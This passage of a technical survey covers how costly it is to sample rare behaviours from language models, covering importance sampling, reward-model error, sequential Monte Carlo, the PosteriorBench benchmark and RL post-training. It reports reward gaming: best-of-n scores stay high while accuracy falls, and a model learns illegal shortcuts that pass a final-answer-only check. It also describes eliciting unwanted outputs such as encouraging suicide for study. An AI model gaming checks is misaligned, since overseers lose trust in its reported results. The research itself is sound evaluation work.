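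The number of samples needed can grow quickly with the length of a text. Suppose a text involves 1,000 independent choices between two equally good phrasings. The base model picks the first phrasing 50% of the time, and the target picks it 60% of the time. By a formula from Chatterjee and Diaconis, each choice adds 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or about 0.020, to the divergence. Over 1,000 choices, L is 20.1, so reweighting needs roughly exp(L), or about 6 × 10⁸, samples. That makes the shift impractical to produce over a long report, even though no reader would notice it in a single paragraph.

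That figure is only a rough estimate. In the example, the log ratio varies by about 6 around its average, so the theorem leaves the required sample size uncertain by a factor of several hundred in either direction. Beh and colleagues removed this uncertainty with an exact condition. For estimates to become reliable as the problem grows harder, the density ratio of outputs drawn from the target must become negligible compared with n.

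*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives a similar lower bound and recommends using it to find both how many draws a given target requires and how far away the target can be for a given number of draws. With 1,000 draws, the limit is a divergence of roughly 7.

All of these results assume a fixed sampling distribution. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a noisy physical system crosses a threshold. At low noise, the probability is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰³, which is far too small to estimate by direct sampling, but the paper's samplers can estimate it with 100,000 simulated paths. They first compute the most likely way for the event to happen and then sample around it. The number of samples needed therefore depends on both the event and the sampling distribution, and a better prompt changes a language model's sampling distribution.

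### When the scorer makes mistakes

So far, whoever does the selecting has known the right weights. In practice a reward model supplies them, and it is least reliable on outputs it has rarely seen. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what this costs. They assume that the reward model's squared error averages ε² over the base model's outputs, and they measure how well the base model covers a target q by the coverage coefficient

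C = the average of q(y)/p(y), for y drawn from q

KL divergence averages the log of the same ratio. Averaging the ratio itself gives the rarest outputs much more weight, and C is never smaller than exp(KL).

| Target | exp(KL) | Coverage coefficient C | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on S | 1/p(S) | 1/p(S) | 1/p(S) |
| Toy tilt, β = 0.2 | 8 | 36 | 60 |
| 1,000 choices, 60% instead of 50% | 6 × 10⁸ | 10¹⁷ | 10⁷⁹ |

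The first column is roughly the number of draws needed for importance sampling, and the last is the average number needed for exact rejection sampling. The two columns agree for plain conditioning but differ by 70 orders of magnitude for the long text, so the number of draws needed to reach q can depend heavily on which method is used.

The middle column determines how large the reward model's average error can be under the target. Suppose some outputs have a total probability of 0.0001 under the base model, and each is either excellent or worthless. A reward model that swaps the scores of the excellent and worthless ones adds only 0.0001 to its average squared error under the base model. But a target that concentrates on these outputs has C = 10,000, and every score under it is wrong. In general, the average error under a target q is at most √(C·ε²) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, where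 ε² is the average squared error under the base model.

Huang and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable in the worst case. For any selection algorithm and any coverage level C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a true reward, a reward model with error ε², and a target with coverage coefficient at most C such that the algorithm's output falls short of the target by at least

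¼ √(C·ε²)

With rewards between 0 and 1, ε² = 0.0001 and C = 1,600, the shortfall is 0.1. The bound holds however many samples the algorithm draws, because drawing more samples from p doesn't help it check whether the reward model is right. The bound describes the worst case, and a particular reward model may happen to be accurate on the rare outputs that matter.

Best-of-n does worse than this bound when n is badly chosen. One part of its shortfall shrinks roughly as C/n, because good candidates are more likely to appear in a larger sample, and another part can grow as √(n·ε²). The second part arises for the same reason as before: best-of-n has density ratios of up to n, so its own coverage coefficient can be as large as n. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's scores stayed high.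 They also give an algorithm that replaces the exponential weight with one that is linear in the score and cut off at zero. With its one parameter set correctly, it matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, and its guarantee doesn't get worse with more samples.

The more accurate the reward model, the more draws it takes to benefit from that accuracy. Huang and colleagues show that even with good coverage, for some problems every algorithm limited to n draws falls short by around 1/n when n is below about 1/ε, where ε is the reward model's error. With a perfect checker, that error is zero, and best-of-n misses a behavior with probability of about exp(−n·p(S)), as in the pass@k formula.

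### Whether learning avoids the price

A selection method starts afresh for every answer, so it is natural to ask whether a system that learns from its draws can do better. One cheap way to learn is to sample once, store the scored outputs and train on them repeatedly. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, calculate what this loses. If q* is the ideal reward tilt and the stored set has total probability q*(stored) under it, the best distribution confined to the stored outputs scores below the optimum by

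β log(1/q*(stored))

This follows from J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖q*), since the distribution on the stored set nearest to q* is q* conditioned on that set. In the toy case, 50 draws miss C about 61% of the time. If they yield only A and B, which have a combined probability of 0.40 under the tilt, the loss at β = 0.2 is about 0.183. This exceeds the optimum of 0.181, so the result is slightly worse than the unmodified base model.

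More passes over the same data can't recover the loss. For tasks with a pass-or-fail check, Shu and colleagues find that a target concentrated on correct answers requires on the order of 1/p reference samples. The calculation leaves out generalization. Training a real network on stored answers also changes the probabilities of outputs that aren't among them.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, consider a stronger learner that chooses its queries based on earlier results and can sample from updated versions of the model. They count separately how many outputs someone has to score and how many the learner has to generate. The number of scores can be small. For an existing algorithm called XPO, it doesn't depend on how well the base model covers good answers, although nobody knows how to run XPO efficiently.

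Here coverage, written C_max, means the largest density ratio of the optimal tilt to the base model. Foster and colleagues prove a worst-case lower bound on the number of outputs a learner must generate. If the model has enough adjustable parameters and the learner scores fewer than an eighth of all possible responses, that number is at least the smaller of C_max and exp(1/(2β)), up to a constant factor. At β = 0.05, exp(1/(2β)) is about 22,000. The bound includes this term because bounded rewards limit how large the density ratio can be.

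In the proof, one good response is hidden among many, and the base model rarely produces it. An updated model produces it often only if the update's direction is almost exactly right. The learner can search through possible updates, which takes a number of attempts exponential in the number of parameters, or sample from the base model until the response appears, which takes about C_max draws. A better learning rule doesn't help, because the learner has nothing to learn from until it first finds the good response.

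The result applies to a simplified class of models, equivalent to a network in which training adjusts only the last layer, and the learner gets no partial credit while searching for the hidden response. Real tasks often give partial credit, since an answer can be half right or a failed attempt can contain a useful first step. Foster and colleagues show that this kind of structure can reduce the number of samples needed. If the optimal tilt is a token-by-token model of the same simple class, a learner that explores one step at a time depends on coverage per token, which can be exponentially better than coverage of the whole output.

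## Can better samplers or prompts avoid that cost?

Better samplers can avoid most of the computation needed to produce a rare behavior if there is a way to tell which partial outputs are worth continuing. Prompts often avoid that computation without evaluating partial outputs, but the resulting outputs can differ from those the unprompted model would have given.

### Ten steps, checked one at a time

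If a behavior takes ten steps, and the base model gets each step right with probability 0.1 when all the earlier ones were right, the behavior has probability 10⁻¹⁰. Someone who can check only finished outputs needs about 10¹⁰ full draws for one success. If each step can be checked separately, they can redraw it until it passes, keep it, and move on to the next. Each step then takes ten tries on average, so the whole output takes about 100 step-draws. The tries add up instead of multiplying because a failure at step seven no longer throws away the first six steps.

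The figure of 100 holds only if every passing prefix (partial output) is equally likely to lead to a finished success. In that case, checking step by step draws from the posterior exactly. But if nine out of ten passing first steps lead to a dead end that no check reveals before step ten, a sampler that keeps the first passing step will get stuck nine times out of ten. Smaller differences in these chances also distort the results, as they do with a grammar mask.

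Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the risk of dead ends by growing many partial outputs, called particles, at once. After each step it weights every particle, then draws a new set of the same size in proportion to the weights, which copies promising particles and drops the rest. In the original example, about 10 of 100 particles pass each step, and copies of them replace the others. The run uses 1,000 step-draws and ends with about ten successes, so each success still takes about 100 step-draws.

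A run can fail because it has too few particles. Ten particles would use only 100 step-draws, but all ten fail at any given step 35% of the time, so only about 1.4% of runs would reach the end. With 100 particles, fewer than 1 run in 1,000 fails this way. But if nine out of ten passing first steps are dead ends, a set of 100 particles contains no good first step 37% of the time, and the sampler can't detect this. Copying also reduces diversity, as Xefteri and colleagues point out, because the surviving particles share a history. In the 100-particle run, two finished successes have the same first step more than half the time.

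### Where the signal for partial outputs comes from

For some tasks, a partial score is easy to build. Xefteri and colleagues wanted to generate sentences with a given grammatical structure, such as "there", a verb, an adverb, an article and a noun. They used a tagger that assigns each word its piece of the structure, so it could score unfinished sentences. With this score and a well-chosen proposal distribution, sequential Monte Carlo raised the match between requested and actual structure (the F1 score, out of 100) from 12 to about 93 for GPT2-large and from 35 to about 93 for Llama3-8B. The partial score must never be zero for a prefix that could still succeed, because the sampler would then discard it.

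Many tasks have no such score. A checker for a mathematics problem may compare only the final number, and a test suite can't run half a program. All partial outputs then have the same weight, so the sampler has no basis for copying one rather than another. Sequential Monte Carlo becomes ordinary importance sampling on whole outputs, and the number of samples needed goes back to about 1/p(S).

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) proposes learning the missing signal by training a network, called a twist function, to predict from a prefix how well the finished output will score. For conditioning on a behavior S, the ideal twist ψ is the probability that the base model will show S if it continues from the prefix. In the ten-step example, ψ is 10⁻¹⁰ at the start, rises tenfold with each correct step, and reaches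 1 at the end.

With the ideal twist, a single draw would be enough. The sampler would multiply the base model's probability for each next token by the ratio of the new ψ to the old one. Over a whole output in S, all the intermediate values of ψ cancel:

p(y) · ψ(y) / ψ(start) = p(y) · 1 / p(S)

This is the posterior. Calculating ψ exactly means summing over every possible continuation, so in practice the sampler uses the learned approximation. Errors in a learned twist waste particles but don't change the target, because the last step still weights each output by its true score. Zhao and colleagues note that drawing candidates from the unmodified base model may require many particles, and suggest using the twist to choose the tokens as well.

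Learning a twist requires examples of success, and a rare behavior provides few. A graded score, such as a classifier's rating of how toxic a text is, helps because the network can learn from it before the first truly toxic output appears. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue in *PosteriorBench* that most behaviors of practical interest, such as an agent trying to hack a website, either happen or don't. Someone then has to design a graded signal for each behavior.

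### Prompting changes the starting distribution

Adding an instruction c to the user's question x changes the output distribution from p(y | x) to p(y | c, x). The limits on reweighting assume a fixed prompt, so they don't cap how much a new prompt can raise a behavior's probability.

When Xun and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, the request "Mention some major social networking tools", about 1 in 20,000 responses mentioned ChatGPT. A one-sentence instruction to mention ChatGPT at the start raised this to 70%, a nearly 14,000-fold increase. To match that rate, best-of-n would need at least that many draws for each answer, while the instruction adds only one sentence for the model to process.

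But the instructed responses were quite different from the unprompted ones. In a typical unprompted response that mentions ChatGPT, the name appears in a list of tools under a heading about artificial intelligence. One instructed response opened by claiming that Google DeepMind had developed ChatGPT and that ChatGPT supplied the assistant's knowledge. Both count as showing the behavior. The difference matters to someone studying how a deployed model goes wrong, because they need outputs that the deployed model would produce. It may not matter to a developer who only wants polite answers.

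Prompts don't always work either. Xefteri and colleagues found that GPT-4 had difficulty following the grammatical structures in their prompts, and in one case it added an adjective that the structure didn't include.

### PosteriorBench

Xun and colleagues built PosteriorBench to measure how efficiently a method can produce a sampler whose outputs resemble the true posterior. They took 20 short user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and sampled 50 million responses to each from Qwen3.5-0.8B, for a total of one billion. They sampled at temperature 1 without truncating the token distribution, and each response was at most 50 tokens long.

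Simple text patterns then labeled every response for seven behaviors:

- an em dash
- a Chinese character
- a mention of ChatGPT
- profanity
- a mention of goblins
- contrastive phrasing of the form "it's not X, it's Y"
- a word repeated three times in a row

These behaviors stand in for more serious unwanted ones. For each behavior, the benchmark uses the prompts on which it was least common, moderately common and most common, giving 21 tasks with probabilities from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. The responses that show the behavior (the "hits") are exact posterior samples. The benchmark holds back 250 hits per task for scoring.

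A sampler passes if at least 10% of its outputs are hits and each output costs at most twice as much as an ordinary response. This rules out plain rejection sampling, which needs about 100,000 draws per hit on the rarest tasks. The benchmark then compares q_S, the distribution of the sampler's hits, with the true posterior p_S in both directions:

- The forward KL divergence, KL(p_S‖q_S), measures coverage. It is high if the sampler gives too little probability to hits that the base model would produce.
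- The reverse KL divergence, KL(q_S‖p_S), measures realism. It is high if the sampler produces hits that the base model would hardly ever produce.

A single missed hit could make the forward KL infinite, so the benchmark caps each response's contribution at 50. It scores a sampler that fails the 10% rule as if the sampler always returned the same hit, written by another language model, which gives a forward KL of about 50.

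The benchmark measures the compute needed to build a sampler by counting inferences. Generating a response, calculating its probability and making one training pass over it each count as one inference. Xun and colleagues estimate that this measure is accurate to within a factor of two, but it leaves out calls to other models, such as the one that writes candidate prompts.

The table lists the main methods and their results on the social networking task. Each result comes from one run. The training methods used their largest budgets, and prompt selection chose from 1,024 candidates.

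| Method | How it works | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Fine-tunes the model on true posterior samples | 2.6 | 2.6 | 40% |
| GFlowNet | Trains the model on its own samples to give each hit its target probability | 4.8 | 1.6 | 94% |
| CTL | Leaves the model frozen and learns a twist function | 23.7 | 3.9 | 83% |
| GDC | Fine-tunes on weighted samples from an earlier copy of the model | 38.0 | 36.5 | 21% |
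| KL-DPG | Fine-tunes on the model's own samples to lower forward KL | 48.2 | 59.1 | 13% |
| JS-DPG | Works like KL-DPG with a different divergence | failed | failed | 0% |
| Prompt selection by estimated realism | Picks the prompt whose hits look most like the base model's | 18.2 | 8.6 | 83% |
| Prompt selection by hit rate | Picks the prompt that gives the most hits | 29.9 | 27.9 | 93% |
| Prompt mixture | Uses one of 16 good prompts at random for each response | 13.0 | 9.5 | 61% |
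| Instruction | Adds one fixed sentence that requests the behavior | 22.0 | 25.6 | 70% |
| Steering | Adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations | failed | failed | 0% |

Averaged over the 21 tasks, prompting and steering improve little beyond about 10⁵ inferences, and their KL divergence stays high in both directions. SFT starts worse but keeps improving, and catches up with them only after about 10⁶ inferences. No training method from earlier work was more efficient than SFT, with the partial exception of GFlowNet, whose reverse KL at its largest budget was lower by less than one standard error. The earlier methods learn from hits they find during training, and they find too few on the rarest tasks.

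SFT still needs about 1/p(S) base-model draws for each hit, but it makes them in advance. For a behavior with probability 10⁻⁵, its largest budget of about 4 million inferences covers about 3 million draws, which contain about 30 hits. The finished sampler needs at most ten draws per hit, compared with 100,000 for the base model. SFT also does more than memorize, since its KL divergences in both directions were lower on every task than those of a sampler that just repeated the training examples.

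Importance sampling could in principle correct a prompted sampler. By the exp(KL) theorem, this takes about exp(KL(p_S‖q_S))/q(S) draws, where q(S) is the hit rate. That is about 5 billion draws for the one-sentence instruction in the table and about 700,000 for the prompt mixture. Sampling the original model without a prompt takes only about 20,000 draws per hit, so on this task prompting makes hits more frequent but increases the number of draws needed for a true posterior sample. The SFT sampler needs about 34 draws.

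Choosing the prompt with the highest hit rate tends to make the mismatch worse. In another task, the model was asked to review *The Old Man and the Sea*, and the behavior was using an em dash. The prompt with the highest hit rate asked for em dashes around section headings. It succeeded 99% of the time, but its reverse KL was 32.9. The prompt chosen for realism asked for em dashes within ordinary prose, and succeeded 17% of the time with a reverse KL of 16.0. Realism was the best criterion on average, and mixing several prompts improved coverage. Blending a sampler's next-token probabilities with the original model's, or letting the original model finish the response, lowered both KL divergences for every method the researchers tried this on.

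### How far the benchmark's results extend

To check whether the results depended on the model's small size, Xun and colleagues also tested prompting and steering on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, using two behaviors per model and a single user prompt. The KL divergences were still high. For Chinese characters, the fixed instruction had a reverse KL of 23.9 on the small model, 28.0 on Qwen3.8-27B and 88.2 on Gemma-4-31B-it. Steering did better than the instruction on Gemma, but both behaviors tested there were ones it had always produced on the small model. They didn't run the training methods on the larger models because of the cost, so it is unknown whether SFT would overtake prompting at the same point.

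They also tested two behaviors that require a language model to detect: directly encouraging the user to commit suicide, and claiming to have a physical body. The small model produced the first at a rate of about 2 in 10,000 and the second at about 9 in 10,000, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse than on the main benchmark, partly because KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a longer response. An explicit instruction to encourage suicide failed the 10% rule in every run. SFT passed, but only after training on the same few examples so many times that it overfitted them.

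Some of SFT's difficulty comes from the 10% rule. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 1%, SFT training could stop earlier, and both of its average KL divergences on the main benchmark fell by more than half at a budget of about 500,000 inferences. The ranking could also change for other behaviors, since the seven main ones are easy to recognize and may not represent more complicated misconduct. KL divergence is also a coarse measure, and two samplers with similarly high values may differ in how useful their outputs are.

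The benchmark gives little evidence about samplers that have a good score for partial responses. Its methods receive only a yes-or-no label for each finished response, and it excludes methods that need a graded score. It also tests Zhao and colleagues' learned twist (CTL) without copying promising particles, the step they designed it for, because a submitted sampler must be able to calculate the probability of any response. CTL's poor results therefore don't show that twisted sequential Monte Carlo would fail where a graded signal exists.

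### Searching a base model instead of training it

On ordinary reasoning problems, fairly simple search can bring a base model close to one trained with reinforcement learning. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use no checker or reward model. They sample from the power distribution, proportional to p(y)^α with α = 4, which reweights each output by the cube of its own probability.

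Low-temperature sampling differs from sampling from the power distribution because it sharpens each token's probability separately, without regard to what follows. Suppose a model starts with "a" 40% of the time and always continues it the same way, and starts with "b" 60% of the time and continues it in one of three equally likely ways. With α = 2, the power distribution squares the probability of each full sequence, which gives "a" a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and "b" a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it starts with "a" 57% of the time. Sampling at the corresponding temperature squares the first-token probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, and starts with "a" only 31% of the time. Karan and Du argue that this difference matters for reasoning, where a token can be likely on average but lead only to unlikely continuations.

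Exact sampling from the power distribution is impractical, so Karan and Du use an approximation. Their algorithm picks a random position in a draft and rewrites everything after it, then keeps or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the two versions are. It extends the text in blocks of 192 tokens and tries ten rewrites per block. They compare it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces the better ones. They trained the GRPO models only on mathematics problems. The figures are percentages of problems answered correctly, with one answer per problem.

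| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, coding (HumanEval) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science (GPQA) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, mathematics (MATH500) | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, coding (HumanEval) | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

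Power sampling comes close to GRPO in mathematics for the Qwen model and beats it in coding. But lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH500. Power sampling's largest win over GRPO, nearly 60 points in coding with the Phi model, is partly because GRPO training made that model worse at coding.

Despite these gains, power sampling can make rare behaviors even harder to sample. In the toy case, raising every probability to the fourth power would move A from 90% to 99.99% and C from 1% to about 0.0000015%. The method helps when the model's most probable individual answers are also more often correct, as they seem to be on these benchmarks. With many attempts per problem, its success rate on MATH500 converges with the base model's.

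Power sampling generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers of 679 tokens, the average on MATH500. Karan and Du compare this with one epoch of GRPO, a single pass through the training problems, with eight sampled answers per problem. Answering a set of questions once by power sampling therefore takes roughly as much computation as one such epoch on a set of the same size, though training runs usually sample more answers and use larger sets. The trained model can then answer new questions with ordinary sampling, whereas power sampling needs the extra tokens every time. The multiplier also grows in proportion to answer length, so with the same settings, an answer of 5,700 tokens would take about 74 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Ten rewrites per block might also be too few for long answers, because algorithms of this kind can take exponentially many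 steps to reach their target distribution.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, allowing 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts per problem. For Qwen2.5-7B on Math500, they compared the two models' pass@k under 24 decoding settings, using the same setting for both. The base model matched or beat the trained one in none of the settings with 1, 2 or 4 attempts, in two with 8 and in 13 with 16. When they could freely choose the setting or search method for the base model alone, they could match the trained model's results at every number of attempts.

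Such matches could be partly luck, since the more methods one tries, the likelier it is that one of them lands near the target. To test for a pattern, Sun and colleagues fitted a rule for how many attempts the base model needs:

N_base ≈ α · N_RL^β

Here α depends on the model and the benchmark, and β on the type of benchmark. For mathematics, β was set to 0.6, so when the trained model gets ten times as many attempts, the base model needs only about four times as many. For science questions and instruction following, β was set to 1, so the two budgets grow in proportion. Across four benchmarks, the rule predicted the trained Qwen2.5-7B's success rates with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. This isn't strong evidence for the formula, because the base model's results with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, predicted those rates about as well.

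Finding these matches took a lot of computing. The experiments for Qwen2.5-7B on Math500 took about 461 hours on H100 GPUs, mostly for eight runs of the more elaborate search methods. Pass@k also leaves out the work of recognizing the correct answer. Most of the trained models came from one fairly simple recipe, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether search can still match a model after much longer reinforcement learning.

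## Does training the model lift the ceiling?

Training can lift the ceiling because it changes the model that the samples come from. But reinforcement learning on a model's own answers can only reinforce successes that the model produces, so much of the limit remains. In studies of open models, it mostly makes the model more likely to solve problems it could already solve. In a few cases, though, the trained model solves problems that the model before training never solved in over a thousand attempts.

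### Why a learner can't use successes it never draws

GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the results below, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives answer i an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is correct and earns 1, and the others earn 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds with probability 0.0001 produces a correct answer in only about one of every 1,250 groups of eight.

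Imitation raises a rare token's logit much faster than reinforcement learning does. If the model gives a token probability π, training on a demonstration that contains the token raises its logit in proportion to 1 − π, the derivative of log π with respect to the logit. Reinforcement learning that rewards the token raises the logit in proportion to π(1 − π) on average, the derivative of π. At π = 10⁻⁶, the first quantity is almost 1 and the second about a millionth. The extra factor of π is the probability that the model samples the token on its own.

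Reinforcing a rare success makes the next one more likely. If the base model succeeds with probability p, best-of-n needs about 1/p draws for every answer it returns, whereas a model in training may need that many only for its first success.

The limits on reweighting apply to one prompt at a time. If a model stored its probabilities for each problem separately, training on one problem couldn't affect another. But a real network uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that helps with an easy problem can raise or lower the success rate on a hard one on which the model never earned a reward. The proofs about reweighting put no limit on the size of the change.

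### Ways past the ceiling

Training can get past the ceiling in at least four ways:

- Partial rewards give credit before a full success. In the ten-step example with a success probability of 10⁻¹⁰, a reward for each correct step gives the model something to learn from in one attempt out of ten.
- Practice on easy problems can carry over to hard ones through the shared weights.
- Demonstrations from people or stronger models contain successes that the model never draws.
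- Tools and environments add new information to the context. A model that doesn't know who directed a film can search for the name, then search for that person's nationality.

Li and Liu sort the effects of training into four regimes by how far the desired behavior is from what the base model already does.

| Regime | Before training | What can make the behavior common |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The behavior appears under ordinary sampling, and the training data covers it well | Imitation or reinforcement learning, with similar results |
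| Tail reweighting | The behavior appears only when one draws many samples | A reward or checker that picks out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | The behavior takes a series of unlikely steps, and ordinary sampling rarely gets through them all | Search, rewards for useful steps, tools or interaction with an environment |
| Unsupported | The model has no reachable output that shows the behavior | New data, stronger pretraining or a different architecture |

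Li and Liu think the first two regimes bring out an ability the model already has. In their view, reinforcement learning creates an ability only when something else, such as search or new information, changes which outputs the model can reach. They therefore reject the common view that reinforcement learning discovers new abilities while imitation only copies. Imitating solutions found by search can teach a model more than rewarding its ordinary samples.

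The boundary between the two middle regimes depends on the sampling budget. The ten-step behavior is in the tail if the budget is 10¹¹ samples, but behind a barrier if it is a thousand. The regimes also leave out carry-over from easier problems, which matters in the experiments below.

### Base models that catch up

The argument that reinforcement learning stays under the ceiling rests mainly on pass@k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In mathematics, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version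 when both had 128 attempts per problem.

Such a crossing can happen when training helps with some problems and hurts with others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Training raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to 0.1%. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model averages 99.9% and the trained model averages 56%.

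Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already in the base models' output distributions. They acknowledge that this argument depends on base models succeeding within realistic budgets of 128 or 1,024 attempts. All six reinforcement learning algorithms they tested left a large gap between the trained model's accuracy in one attempt and the base model's in 256.

Wu and colleagues compared models question by question, which shows gains and losses that an average would hide. ProRL-1.5B-v2 was trained from a distilled checkpoint, which had already learned from the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. It solved 48 questions that the checkpoint never solved, but failed on 175 that the checkpoint had solved at least once. Each model got 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark. Losses exceeded gains for all eight trained models.

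If training had left every success rate unchanged, luck would produce about as many gains as losses, so chance is very unlikely to explain 48 gains against 175 losses. It could plausibly explain the 16 gains and 23 losses for a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model.

The raw counts also overstate the imbalance, because ProRL's starting model had already solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, which left far fewer to gain than to lose. The trained model solved 5.7% of the questions that the starting model had failed, and failed 6.8% of those that it had solved.

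On most questions, training changed how often the model succeeded but not whether it could. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL raised accuracy with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but the base model and the ProRL model both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. A user who gets one answer would notice this improvement, but the count of newly solved questions leaves it out. On a task about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other puzzle tasks, the ProRL model led at every number of attempts tested.

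An ideal reward tilt could not have caused the losses, since it never removes a question from the accessible set. Real training departs from that ideal and can make correct answers either rarer or more common. In another of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the losses grew as training continued. After 30 steps, a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model had gained 13 olympiad problems and lost 22, and after 300 steps it had gained 5 and lost 61.

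Part of the explanation may be that trained models produce fewer distinct answers. Across several mathematics benchmarks, ProRL raised average accuracy from 54.5% to 65.4% while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66 nats, comparable to going from about 3.7 equally common answers to 1.9. Average uncertainty about the next token rose slightly, so the model varied its wording more while reaching the same answers more often. This concentration helps when the favored answer is correct but makes extra attempts less useful when it is wrong.

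### Saturated benchmarks and lucky answers

Common mathematics benchmarks can't settle whether training teaches a model to solve new problems, because base models already solve most of them given enough attempts. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved all 40 problems in AMC23, a set of American competition problems, and 96.4% of MATH500 within 256 attempts. Training could therefore add at most 18 problems to those the model can solve on these two benchmarks, while more than 500 could be lost.

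Lucky guesses are another problem, especially on AIME, where answers are short whole numbers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models often reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, so pass@k overstates their ability. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the written reasoning are correct. A smaller language model judged each attempt's reasoning several times, and the researchers read some of the doubtful cases themselves.

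They applied both measures to Qwen2.5-32B and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. By the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model can't have memorized the solutions. The two models differed little on MATH500 and AMC23. On Minerva, the trained model did no better than the base model, possibly because its training problems all had whole-number answers.

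Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning on the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they show that base models sometimes solve hard problems with valid reasoning. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this happens less often than pass@k implies.

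The conclusion depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge accepts bad reasoning, this probably raises the base model's score more and makes the gap look smaller. If it rejects correct but untidy reasoning, this probably lowers the base model's score more, and part of the gap would come from the judge's errors. Manual checks reduce this risk but can't cover all the answers.

Coding provides better evidence because a program is unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its distilled starting model on most versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts. However, for what appears to be the same trained model, Wu and colleagues counted 23 gains and 47 losses across their non-mathematical tasks, which include LiveCodeBench. Both results can be right, since those tasks also cover factual questions,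 science and puzzles. Training may expand what a model can do in programming but make it fail at some other tasks it could do before.

### Problems that only the trained model solves

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tried to avoid guessing and memorization by inventing an artificial task and pretraining a small model on it from scratch. The task's rules replace short strings with single letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". Pretraining used random chains of single-rule steps, forward and backward. In the test, the model had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens.

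At the lowest of five difficulty levels, a solution that applies one rule at a time fits within the limit. At level 2 it exceeds the limit by one step, and each higher level adds another. Given up to 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level, the pretrained model solved 62.5% of them at level 1, 18.75% at level 2, 6.25% at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. The researchers then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using only problems from levels 1 to 3. The trained model could solve problems from levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

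The trained model did this by learning shortcuts that combine more than one rule in a single step, although every step in its pretraining data had applied only one. For example, since "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the string "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". The trained model learned to go from "bae" to "a" directly. Early in training, it mostly got better at single-rule steps. Shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single-rule steps. The model reused many shortcuts on later problems.

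Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model only on its own successful attempts, worked less well. It improved faster at first but then leveled off, and it produced many illegal shortcuts. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so an attempt with an illegal step could still count as a success.

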